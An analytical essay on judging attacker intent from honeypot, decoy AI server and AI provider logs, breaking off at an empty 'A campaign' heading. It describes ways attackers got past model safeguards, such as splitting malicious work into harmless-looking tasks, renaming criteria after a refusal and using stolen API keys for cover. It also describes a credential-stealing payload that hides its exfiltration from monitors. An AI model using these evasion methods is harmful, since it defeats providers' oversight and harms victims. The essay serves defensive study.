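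A researcher with one decoy per city can't tell whether differences in traffic come from the cities or from the particular addresses. Valeros, Rigaki and Garcia (2023), in *Attacker Profiling Through Analysis of Attack Patterns in Geographically Distributed Honeypots*, rented one machine in each of eight cities from the same company. In 40 days, the Frankfurt machine recorded 1.4 million connections and the New York machine 299,000. Attackers could prefer Frankfurt, or the address there could have drawn more traffic by chance.

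Rented cloud addresses also receive some traffic meant for the previous tenant, which should dwindle after that tenant leaves. Kempen and colleagues found that daily packets per address fell from about 1,000 to under 800 in just over two weeks. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one network's on-off bursts caused the steepest fall, which was at the cloud company Vultr, and Amazon was the only other company with a significant decline.

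Random probing is hopeless in IPv6, so a telescope has to advertise itself to receive much traffic. For *A Detailed Measurement View on IPv6 Scanners*, Egloff, Hiesgen and colleagues (2025) ran four telescopes for eleven months. Scanners sent little traffic to a silent block of addresses inside a larger network, but came quickly when the researchers announced a block to the Internet's routing system, which tells other networks where to send packets. Packet arrivals rose by 286% as the researchers announced more blocks. Lures attract still more traffic, but Egloff and colleagues warn that they bias the sample, because each one attracts the scanners that look for that kind of lure.

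### Decoys that attackers recognise

Most decoys only imitate a server, and the imitation has flaws. In *Bitter Harvest*, Vetterl and Clayton (2018) noticed that popular decoy programs handle connections with off-the-shelf code libraries, which reply slightly differently from the systems they copy. One well-chosen packet is enough to reveal the difference. They tuned their test to mislabel decoys and real servers at the same rate, which was 1.83%. Their Internet-wide scans found 7,605 decoys of nine types. In *Gotta catch 'em all*, Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2021) combined several tests to reduce false alarms and found 21,855 decoys among 2.9 billion addresses.

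Attackers can also use simpler checks. They can try a user name and password that no real server would accept. If the login succeeds, the server is a decoy that lets everybody in, as OffSeq's *More Honeypot Fingerprinting Scans* explains. They can also look up an address's Honeyscore on Shodan, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to be a decoy. According to *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, a study of decoy industrial controllers found that 70.3% of the addresses scoring 0.5 or more were decoys. An attacker who relied on the score would avoid some decoys but also skip some real machines.

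An attacker who recognises a decoy can leave before doing anything revealing, so decoy records probably contain too many crude, automated attacks and too few careful ones. The size of this effect is unclear. Izhikevich and colleagues note that most recognition methods require logging in, which GreyNoise's decoys do not allow, but they accept that sophisticated attackers could use other methods and so be missing from their study. Vetterl and Clayton, and Srinivasa and colleagues, measured how many decoys an attacker could find, but their figures are little help in estimating how many attackers look for them.

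### Counting addresses instead of attackers

Many studies count source addresses and call the total "attackers". Valeros and colleagues explicitly define an attacker as a source address and an attack as any connection to one of their machines, which gives 265,423 attackers and 4.7 million attacks in 40 days. They acknowledge that the attacker total includes benign scanners. The machines offered no services, so nobody could try to log in, and hardly any of the 4.7 million connections would count as an attack by Izhikevich and colleagues' standard. Almost three-quarters of the "attackers" contacted one port on one machine.

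An address can also be shared by many people. Internet providers have run short of IPv4 addresses, so they often put hundreds of customers behind one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) identified such addresses in a content delivery network's logs by their traffic patterns. One household's requests are erratic, but those of a hundred households add up to a smooth daily wave. They classed an address as massively shared if its strongest cycle was 24 hours long and three simple waves could reproduce more than 70% of the variation in its hourly requests. When they tested the method by combining traffic from single-subscriber addresses, they needed 45 to 160 of them to meet these criteria.

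Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met the criterion, but they sent 41% of all IPv4 requests. In Somalia, their share was 97%. Because many users share each of these addresses, one hostile user can make all the others look hostile, and fifty hostile users can look like one.

Changing addresses cause the opposite error. CAIDA's *Dynamic IP Addresses*, a slide about infected computers, reports at most about 180,000 addresses in any two hours but more than four million over roughly a week. Many of the four million were probably the same machines under new addresses. To check for this, CAIDA suggests comparing the total number of addresses ever recorded in each small block with the highest number active at once. A high total with a low maximum suggests that the same machines appeared under several addresses.

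*Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) notes that changing IP addresses begin to distort counts of infected machines after about 24 hours. The study therefore counted over shorter periods, which risked missing many infected machines. No single correction factor would work, because the ratio of addresses to machines differs between countries.

Attackers can also change addresses deliberately by sending their traffic through proxies, often home connections whose owners may not know about it. GreyNoise's *The Invisible Army* (2026) examined 4 billion sessions, recorded over 90 days, that the company classed as malicious. Home connections accounted for 39% of the addresses but only 22% of the sessions, and 78% of the home addresses appeared only once or twice, so a blocklist would usually add them too late.

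In January 2026 a disruption cut the capacity of IPIDEA, a large proxy network, by about 40%. According to Help Net Security's *Residential proxies make a mockery of IP-based defenses*, sessions from home connections with IPIDEA's characteristics fell by 46% between December and February, while sessions from data centres rose. GreyNoise infers that the operators replaced the lost home connections with rented servers. Anyone who counted only home addresses would have reported a success, although the operators may mostly have switched to those servers.

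The source address in a packet may even be forged. In October 2024, someone sent packets that looked like SSH attacks from relays in the Tor anonymity network, which are volunteers' computers that pass on other people's traffic. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) explains that the sender aimed the packets at honeypots and at networks that send abuse complaints, sometimes automatically. Hosting companies then forwarded the complaints to the relays' operators, most of whose machines had sent no SSH traffic. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) says that volunteers and GreyNoise helped find the source, which went offline on 7 November.

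This sender only wanted to get the relays into trouble and, unlike a scanner, did not need the replies. Forged packets rarely lead to a completed connection because the replies go to the innocent address. A decoy that counts only completed connections is therefore mostly safe from this trick, but a telescope that never replies is still vulnerable to it.

### Which errors carry over to AI logs?

The biggest difference is that almost all visitors to an AI service are customers. Researchers often treat any contact with a decoy as hostile because, as Srinivasa et al. (2023) put it, "benign users have no reason to contact a honeypot". Acknowledged scanners and leftover traffic already weaken this assumption, and it is false for an AI service. Izhikevich and colleagues could treat a login attempt as evidence of an attack because nobody had permission to log in to their decoys, whereas an AI service's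 customers pay to send it prompts.

The reliability of a warning sign depends on what share of the sessions are hostile. Suppose a sign appears in every hostile session and in one of every 200 harmless ones. If a decoy has 1,000 sessions and half are hostile, the sign flags all 500 hostile sessions and two or three harmless ones. If an AI service has 100,000 sessions and 100 are hostile, it flags those 100 and about 500 harmless ones. An AI provider using methods that work well on a telescope could therefore accuse mostly innocent people.

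Richter and Berger's servers are a halfway case because they had legitimate visitors. The study tried to exclude these visitors by ignoring the web ports they use and examining only traffic to ports that offered no service. Some visitors got into the data anyway. Most of the apparent scans of the public addresses used two ports that some computers try automatically when they connect to a website, and Richter and Berger concluded that most of these packets were probably not real scans. An AI provider can't filter out customers by port, because customers and attackers send prompts to the same one. Decoy AI servers avoid this problem but have the same biases as other decoys.

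Vantage-point bias applies to AI logs almost unchanged. A provider's log covers only its own products, and different products attract different senders. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that spread their traffic over Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so an investigator with just the API log would see only part of each campaign. Senders might also move to where providers keep the fewest records, as SSH attackers may do when they skip telescopes. An obvious choice would be a customer account whose text the provider does not keep.

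Attackers' choice of targets can also distort the picture. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A log for the new model alone would have shown a sudden wave of hostile requests, much as the Stanford decoys did after a search engine listed them, even though the same people had been at work the day before. This is only one case, described by the company that was targeted, but it makes comparisons between models risky. A model may get more hostile traffic because it is better or newer, even if there are no more attackers than before.

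The differences between neighbouring decoys apply directly to self-hosted model servers, because each server has its own address and history. They matter less for a large hosted service, where everybody uses the same few endpoints. Small samples can still mislead there, because one campaign can dominate the traffic of a few accounts and be absent from the rest. Attackers' ability to recognise decoys also matters less, because an attacker who wants answers from a real model has no decoy to detect unless the provider has planted one.

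Counting accounts can be as misleading as counting addresses. One business account, like a shared address, may serve thousands of people. A single operator can also run many accounts. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that the company banned. Counting those accounts would exaggerate the number of operators more than 20,000-fold.

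IP addresses are only of limited help in linking those accounts. If 41% of ordinary web requests over IPv4 come from massively shared addresses, two accounts with the same address may well belong to unrelated people, though the share could differ for AI services. Different addresses are equally weak evidence of different people, since anyone can rent a proxy.

Forged source addresses are the one problem that a hosted AI service largely avoids. The service answers only over a completed connection and normally requires a valid key, so a sender with a false address would get no answer. But stolen keys can do similar harm, because a provider that suspends the account punishes the victim of the theft, as the hosting companies' complaints punished the Tor volunteers.

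## What reaches decoy AI servers?

Researchers without access to a provider's logs can set up decoy model servers and record who contacts them, as several groups did in 2026. Most visitors only asked which models a server offered. Some of the most clearly hostile ones wanted the passwords and keys on the machine and never sent the model a prompt. The groups recorded similar behaviour but disagreed about what the visitors intended.

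### Four sets of decoys

The decoys imitate programs that companies and hobbyists use to run AI on their own machines. Ollama and vLLM run models directly. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to several AI providers and stores the company's key for each.

For *OllamaDrama*, researchers at the Technical University of Denmark set up four fake Ollama servers with no model behind them and ran them for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave only fixed answers, while the other could also do simple sums, repeat a phrase on request and remember a visitor's earlier requests.

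*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a single server that imitates 14 services, including Ollama, LiteLLM and the commercial APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. The server picks its replies from prepared sets and never runs anything a visitor sends. Over eight weeks, 71% of the addresses that contacted it sent only one request. Hammouchi and Lenzini present the deployment as a check that their system works and make no claims about attackers in general.

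HIVE-AI, by Yáñez and Tobón, imitates five AI services and ran at one site for 20 days. According to *OllamaDrama*, its main purpose was to test an automated method of analysing the captured traffic. The largest network belongs to Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection to AI services. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) covers the first four weeks of Vectoral's 14 decoys, which imitated LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama from late October.

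| Decoys | Size | Period | Requests | Addresses | Requests per address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OllamaDrama | 4 servers | 84 days | 290,887 | 2,793 | 104 |
| InferD | 1 server, 14 services | 8 weeks | 24,192 | 2,342 | 10 |
| HIVE-AI | 1 site, 5 services | 20 days | 16,682 | 1,229 | 14 |
| Vectoral | 14 servers | 4 weeks | 426,832 | 11,312 | 38 |

Adding up the address column would count some scanners twice. For example, InferD and OllamaDrama were both running in early July, so a scanner that covered the whole Internet would have reached both.

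Comparing the rows is also risky because the studies counted different things. OllamaDrama's total is the sum of the requests to Ollama's own functions, so it apparently leaves out visitors who asked only for something else. Vectoral counted every request, and about 14% of them were searches for secret files or attacks on software that the decoys did not imitate, such as WordPress. The studies' rates also depend on what counts as a decoy. InferD received about 430 requests per decoy per day if its server counts as one decoy, but 31 if each imitated service counts as one.

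Running more decoys also reveals more addresses. In OllamaDrama, 65% of addresses contacted only one of the four servers and 8% contacted all four, so a study with one server would have recorded far fewer addresses.

A few persistent programs can dominate the request totals. In the OllamaDrama study, one address sent 63,690 requests, 22% of all those recorded, to a single fixed-answer decoy in Frankfurt. That decoy received 156,169 requests in total, while a more capable neighbouring decoy received 67,119, although each had about 1,400 visiting addresses. The one address accounts for more than half of the difference. The study associates fixed-answer decoys with long runs of automatic retries, so poor answers may increase a decoy's traffic.

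A rise in attack attempts doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attackers. Boero (2026) reports in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* that attempts to attack AI systems rose by about 800% in six months at MadPot, Amazon's decoy network. A few persistent senders could have caused this roughly ninefold increase.

### What the visitors asked for

Most requests in these studies were for information about what the server runs. In OllamaDrama, 79% of requests were only for information about the models or the software version. Vectoral's figure for a similar category is 76.5%. At InferD, requests for the model list or the server's front page made up 64%.

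The studies differ on how many visitors go on to use the model. Lenhard found that about 6% of addresses ever asked the model to generate text, while 36% of the addresses in OllamaDrama called Ollama's main function for generating text. OllamaDrama's narrower count of addresses explains little of the gap, because Vectoral's share would still have been roughly 7% if it had counted only the 9,853 addresses that asked for an inventory. OllamaDrama ran three times as long, which gave each address more time to send a prompt, and LiteLLM and vLLM may attract more general-purpose scanners than Ollama does. Nobody has tested either explanation.

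Few of the prompts gave the model useful work. Of the 52,994 requests to OllamaDrama's main text function, 60% were arithmetic, such as multiplying 7 by 8. Others were requests to repeat a number or reverse a string of random letters. Only 51 prompts across both text functions were requests for computer code. At Vectoral's decoys, the most common type of prompt was a riddle about a farmer whose sheep run away, and one client asked 6,408 times for the product of 17 and 19.

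These puzzles probably check whether a real model is answering. The number of sheep changed each time, which Lenhard takes as a precaution against canned replies. In OllamaDrama, 1,531 of the 1,536 requests to reverse a string were different from one another, so a decoy could not have passed by storing the answers. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that InferD would fail such a test, but they expect only a small, sophisticated minority of visitors to try one. OllamaDrama's prompts suggest that such tests are routine, at least by number of requests. The study does not report how many addresses sent these requests or whether the senders checked the answers.

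Openly dangerous prompts were rare. OllamaDrama recorded 19 "toxic" ones, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe, among about 56,000 requests to use a model. Vectoral counted 1.8% of all its requests as jailbreaks or attempts to extract the model's hidden instructions, but these came from only 32 addresses. The two figures measure different things because OllamaDrama put extraction attempts in the same category as innocent questions about the model's name.

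Jailbreaks may be scarce at decoys partly because visitors to an open Ollama server can choose the model. OllamaDrama recorded 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests. Someone with such a model has little need for a jailbreak. A customer of a hosted service can't switch to one, so the scarcity of jailbreaks at decoys is poor evidence of how common they are in a provider's logs.

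The most damaging requests mostly went to functions that manage the server. In OllamaDrama, 45 addresses sent 3,832 requests to download models, some of which gave the path of a password file or a store of cloud credentials instead of a model name. Other visitors tried to install a cryptocurrency miner, or to create a model that would ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. Some visitors to Vectoral's decoys tried to replace the model. Lenhard points out that whoever controls a model's replies could use them to attack the developers who rely on it.

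InferD's most important finding was an attempt to steal credentials through its fake LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM has a function for testing connections to outside tools, and in vulnerable versions a visitor can use it to run a command on the server. Three addresses sent the gateway 601 requests, each carrying a hidden program to collect credentials in stages. The program would search running programs for about 80 named settings likely to contain keys, including those for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would then look through configuration files, request identity tokens from the cloud provider and use them to open the owner's password stores. It would send the stolen data back inside the reply to the original request, so a monitor that checked only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss it.

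### From a probe to a motive

A request for a list of models could have almost any purpose. Someone looking to steal computing power, an attacker choosing a target and an academic counting open servers would all start with it. Each research group therefore had to use other evidence, some of it much better than the rest.

GreyNoise, in *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026), reached opposite verdicts on two campaigns against its fake Ollama servers. One ran from October 2025 to January 2026 and used 62 addresses in 27 countries. The senders tested for server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider make a server contact an address of the outsider's choice. They tried to make the server contact a callback service, which would record the contact and so confirm the weakness. GreyNoise judged that the senders were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", because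 callbacks are a standard technique in vulnerability research. It had some doubts because the campaign was large and peaked over Christmas, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours.

Callback tests are weak evidence of good intentions, because attackers also want to know which servers are vulnerable. OllamaDrama recorded the same kind of test and listed it among its attacks. A count of hostile senders would therefore include these people in OllamaDrama but not in the other study.

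The other campaign GreyNoise recorded looked more innocent. Starting on 28 December, requests for at least 73 different models came from two addresses, mostly with prompts such as "hi" or a question about how many states the US has. These two addresses accounted for 80,469 of the 91,403 sessions GreyNoise recorded in the whole period. GreyNoise called the sender a professional threat actor building a list of targets, mainly because the same addresses had been used in attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws elsewhere.

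That record is better evidence about the sender than any of the prompts. But it describes the addresses, not this particular activity, and several people can use a rented server, at once or one after another. GreyNoise also argued that 80,000 requests "represent investment", which is less persuasive. Over 11 days, 80,469 sessions is about one every 12 seconds, a rate a simple program on a cheap computer could sustain.

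Others repeated GreyNoise's assessment with more certainty. A newsletter, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, quoted it and called it "the first public confirmation" of its kind, although GreyNoise had confirmed only what the two addresses did and had inferred the purpose.

Stevens, of the SANS Internet Storm Center, attributed the question about American states to people looking for free use of a model. The two readings may both be right, since a list of open servers is useful to people who want free answers and to people who want to break in. Some prompts sent to Vectoral's decoys fit Stevens's reading better. The senders asked for the exact name of the underlying model and told it not to repeat the alias they had supplied. The quality of the model matters much more to somebody who wants to use it or resell access than to somebody who wants the passwords on the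 machine.

Free use still harms the owner, who pays for the electricity or, if a gateway forwards the requests to a commercial provider, for each request. Judged by the three questions about a log entry, such a sender may write nothing dangerous and intend no harm, but lacks authorisation.

Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, drew a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. Between 22 February and 3 June 2026, its decoys received about 60,000 server status checks from 235 addresses and about 31,000 requests for model lists from roughly 1,000 addresses. Zenity acknowledged that researchers and bug hunters use the same techniques, but concluded that a broader malicious campaign was likely because nobody had verified the senders' intentions, there were so many requests, and other security services had flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses.

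Traffic is classed as unknown-intent because its purpose is unverified, so the lack of a verified purpose can't also be evidence of malice. Two programs seem to account for almost three-quarters of the 60,000 requests. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times, and the other sent "hello" to 31 models in about 23,000 requests. The flags are better evidence, but they cover only ten of more than 1,400 addresses. They may also be partly circular if the services flagged these addresses for scanning.

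Zenity's report mentions stronger evidence only in passing. The program that sent "hello" also tried 40 different keys, including "sk-1234", the example key in LiteLLM's instructions. It was trying to get past a login, which would count as an attack by the standard that Izhikevich and colleagues used for conventional decoys. The method can work. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 real gateways accepted this key.

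But Wiz presumably had to try the key on those gateways to find out. If one had been a decoy, its log would have shown a security company's survey as a stranger trying to log in with a default password. An attempted login is good evidence that the sender lacks permission, but only moderate evidence of harmful intent.

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* avoids such difficulties by treating every interaction with its decoys as coming from a real attacker. This is a reasonable precaution for a company that wants to block suspicious traffic, since blocking a benign scanner does little harm. But it would overcount attackers by including companies such as Wiz that run surveys.

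Hammouchi and Lenzini had better evidence than GreyNoise or Zenity but made more cautious claims. The credential-collecting program they describe came in two versions. A mobile connection in Tunisia sent the first, and three days later two rented servers in Germany sent a longer version that could also search Microsoft's cloud. All three senders used the same unusual client name. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that the senders probably shared a tool and that somebody was still developing it. They decline to say that one person was responsible, and describe the signs as "suggestive of operational rather than research scanning".

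They could perhaps have gone a little further, because the program does far more than a test requires. A researcher can show that a server will run commands by asking it to print a word or contact a callback service, without opening the owner's password stores. Comparing a request with the minimum a tester would need is more useful than asking whether a technique looks aggressive.

The same comparison suggests the opposite for a campaign in OllamaDrama. One sender, on a Russian Internet provider's network, tried a series of known Ollama flaws and named its fake models after the flaws' catalogue numbers, some of which were wrong or did not exist. One request told the model to send users' data to an address in a domain reserved for written examples, where no data would arrive. That request, at least, looks like a test of whether an attack would work, although OllamaDrama calls the activity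 an exploitation campaign. The sender also asked the server for its cloud settings, which can include real credentials, so the motive is unclear.

Decoys that let an attack proceed can settle some of these cases. Visitors to Wiz's decoys exploited a flaw in LiteLLM to install a cryptocurrency miner and then deleted the installation files, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The security company Sekoia ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and one intruder stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its agent. InferD runs nothing, so it could record what visitors intended to do to the server but not what they would have done next.

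### ARTEX and the stolen keys

Some attackers revealed their purpose by using a decoy as the model for their own AI agents. With each request, an agent's program sends the model a record that includes the agent's instructions, the commands it has run and what it has found. The model uses this record to generate the next step. Whoever operates the model server can read the whole record.

Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported such a case in *Amazon Threat Intelligence observes threat actors running cybercrime campaigns with ARTEX AI agents* (2026). The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool that directs language models through the stages of a break-in. They contacted MadPot decoys between 3 October and 5 November 2026. Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises the records, which described work against "hundreds of targets".

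In one campaign, the agents searched the Internet for gateways such as LiteLLM and took the AI providers' keys stored in them. They graded a lead as level 1, a working key as level 2, and a find with a measurable payoff, such as a balance the thieves could spend, as level 3. They gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days. Working keys went into a shared pool, which gave access to the models that ran further searches. Another campaign tried to pass the identity checks of two cryptocurrency exchanges with deepfake video, and failed in every recorded attempt.

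The tool itself was poor evidence of any of this. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) notes that ARTEX's developer released it in July, describing it as a tool for authorised security testing. Criminals were using it by August. The developer withdrew it on 8 October, but copies remain in circulation. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that researchers found more than 1,400 ARTEX installations exposed to the Internet, at least a tenth of which were used alongside other malicious tools. The presence of ARTEX alone doesn't show what the rest were used for.

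A log entry that names ARTEX would therefore be ambiguous, much like the ZMap fingerprint in a telescope's records. The records that the agents sent to Amazon were far more informative because they graded working keys by how much money they would yield. A hired tester would report a working key to its owner and have no reason to grade it that way. But Amazon's cases cannot show how much ARTEX use is criminal, because they include only people who sent their agents' work to a stranger's server. A professional tester protecting a client's secrets would be unlikely to do that.

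Labels chosen by senders are even less reliable. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warns that attackers may put reassuring words such as "authorized" or "security-scan" in the client name their programs send. One ARTEX client sent the name "artex-auth-pentest".

*Bring Your Own Agent*, from Zenity Labs, describes a similar claim in a prompt. The prompt gave an agent "FULL AUTHORIZATION" for a penetration test of a French auction site, but also told it never to mention Strix, the testing tool, in anything it sent. Hiding the tool's name doesn't prove hostile intent, since companies sometimes hire testers to see whether their staff notice an intrusion. It is harder to explain why an authorized tester would run the test through a third party's exposed server.

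OllamaDrama recorded no one using its decoys to direct attacks on others. The decoys had no model. An agent that received fixed answers or simple sums could not have made progress, so its operator would soon have looked elsewhere.

Some people who send their work to a decoy may not know whose server it is. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that somebody found and added to a service offering "free" models to others. The decoy then received a real programming session, including the user's files and working directories. The programmer may have believed the service was legitimate. Counting every prompt to a decoy as misuse would label this programmer an attacker.

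### What decoys miss

OllamaDrama reports 19 toxic prompts in 56,000 requests to decoy servers. This can't be used to estimate the rate of toxic prompts on a commercial service, because decoys have no paying customers, and most requests to a commercial service are ordinary work.

Careful attackers are also either absent from InferD's data or not identifiable in it. InferD can reply in milliseconds, while a real model usually needs seconds, and InferD cannot answer arithmetic questions. An attacker who noticed either flaw and left after one request would be counted among the 71% of addresses that sent only one. Nobody used any of the fake keys planted in InferD, and it recorded no extended sessions by AI agents. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this mainly to their short deployment at one site, but add that the most capable visitors are best able to recognise the decoy, so they treat their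 count of sophisticated activity as a minimum.

Misuse of hosted frontier models happens on the providers' own systems. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, for data theft and extortion that potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and government bodies. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several more criminal operations that had relied on Claude Code for weeks at a time. None of this work would have passed through a fake Ollama server. The models that visitors requested from InferD were mostly small ones that run on home computers, although Hammouchi and Lenzini point out that a fake Ollama server naturally attracts people who want such models.

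Researchers have found one other way to read attackers' prompts without a provider's help. Programs such as Claude Code save a log of prompts on the user's computer, and Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, has collected many of these logs from attackers who left them exposed. In the logs, some people used AI to write malicious software and others used it to expand criminal operations. A third group, which Talos describes as large, used it to hunt for bug bounties or research vulnerabilities.

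## Which signals in a provider's logs point to a user's purpose?

A hosted provider can follow a sender for longer than a decoy can. Its logs connect each request to a session, each session to an account, and sometimes one account to hundreds of others under the same control. The best public evidence of what these records reveal comes from providers' own case reports, which are a selected sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. The report describes in detail what investigators found, but rarely what prompted them to investigate.

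### One request

A careless user can reveal their purpose in a single request. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write briefings that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls. An operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to fabricate news stories. A named target can be just as revealing. A China-based researcher had Claude build software for planning attacks on air defences. This could have been a general exercise until the researcher changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan, including major air bases.

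Named targets are less useful in ordinary security work, because a hired tester must name the client's server just as an intruder names the victim's. Filters that act on single requests mainly catch careless users. Claude refused nine in ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spyware and phishing pages, but its safeguards did less well when the developer split the work into web-development tasks that were harmless on their own.

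In some fields, no amount of text reveals a user's purpose. One researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The atlas also covered molecules that paralyse. Anthropic does not claim that this researcher meant harm, and it adds that some scientists may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so even knowing what they believed would not have revealed the programme's purpose.

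### A session

Lee argues for studying sessions because of the patterns within them. Refusals accumulate, the wording becomes more or less unusual, and the gaps between requests vary little for bots and a lot for people. Timing is now much weaker evidence of misuse, because many honest customers also run automated agents.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes operators who directed Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. The agent did 80–90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations a second. Anthropic treats this speed as proof that the model was working largely by itself, which seems right, but a legitimate security-testing firm using the same agent would work just as fast. Anthropic also took the much larger volume of data going into the model than text coming out as confirmation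 that it was analysing stolen information, but an agent checking a company's own accounts would leave the same pattern.

The operators' software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, but does not say which detector or threshold was involved. The order of the jobs was also a better sign of purpose than any single job. In one intrusion, the agent logged in with harvested credentials, copied password hashes, created a hidden account for later use and sorted the data by its intelligence value. A tester would not need to sort the data, only to show that an intruder could reach it.

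How a sender reacts to a refusal is another clue, but honest people also rephrase requests that a filter has misread, so it helps to check whether the sender changed the goal or only the wording. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. The new names are good evidence that the operator understood the objection, which the original request could not show.

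The timing of sessions can also match events outside the log. A group in northern Yemen was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and within hours of an apparently failed test firing, the group returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. But it had spread its work over many sessions so that none would reveal the whole aim. An investigator who judged each session separately would have struggled to see that aim, as would one who judged each request separately.

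Splitting a task into separate requests is harder with agents, because an agent needs a record of yesterday's work to continue it. Anthropic found influence operations that loaded nearly identical instruction files into hundreds of sessions. One file described a mission "to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". A careful operator can still keep such a record out of the provider's logs. In the espionage case, the operators' own software kept track of the attack and gave Claude only the next task.

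### An account

Account records add payment details, sign-up information, location and history, which are better evidence of concealment than of harm. One account in Anthropic's biology cases had a randomly generated e-mail address, created shortly before use, and its operators logged in through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. A scientist used the account to draft a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its sign-up details described the reseller and provided almost no evidence about the scientist.

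Hiding one's location is also an ambiguous signal. Anthropic does not serve some countries, so a scientist there must hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned the venom researcher for evading the regional restriction. Anthropic can enforce that rule without deciding what the researcher intended, so such a ban should not count as a finding of hostile purpose.

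A clean account history is weak evidence of innocence. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team that was developing software for attack drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who checked one of these accounts at random would probably have cleared it.

A user's history is more useful when it shows continuing work on the same code. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described Russian-speaking malware developers who obtained harmless-looking pieces of code after the model had refused openly malicious requests. They used a few accounts and kept returning to the same code, which OpenAI interpreted as ongoing development rather than occasional testing. Outside the log, the developers had posted about their work in criminal groups' Telegram channels, but OpenAI said only that the accounts "appear to be affiliated" with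 those groups.

### Stolen keys

All these account signals describe the wrong person if somebody has stolen the key. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) examines such theft, using incidents that Google's security business Mandiant investigated for victims. Sugue (2026) summarises the signs in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. In several incidents, the thieves switched on model services that the victim had never used. In one, they made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, an average of at least 17 a second.

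The spending also stands out. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's figures of more than $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and up to $1 million in total before the victim cut off access. Sugue reports that one thief repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts while watching the victim's billing page. A new service or a jump in spending could also mean that the customer has launched a product, and the provider often can't tell whether it is theft or a launch. The customer can find out by asking its own staff. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation as a critical incident.

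These signs can show that the wrong person has the key, but not what that person wants from the model. According to Google, some criminals steal access and others resell it through gateways. One reseller offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. Its customers could have included students who wanted a lower price as well as criminals trying to hide their activity. Google attributes the thefts to various financially motivated groups, but that description covers the thieves and resellers, not everyone who bought from them.

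Patient thieves can also avoid sudden spending, which is a sign of a stolen key. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched public software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated between them, so the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. Criminals associated with the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic lists three benefits of a stolen key: resale value, free computing and "cover".

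If someone uses a stolen API key without causing unusual traffic, the content of the requests may be the best remaining clue. A company that has used its key only to summarise invoices has no obvious reason to start looking for flaws in a political party's website. The provider needs a record of the owner's normal use to spot such a change, and this method fails if the owner is a security firm or a reseller with thousands of users.

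### A campaign

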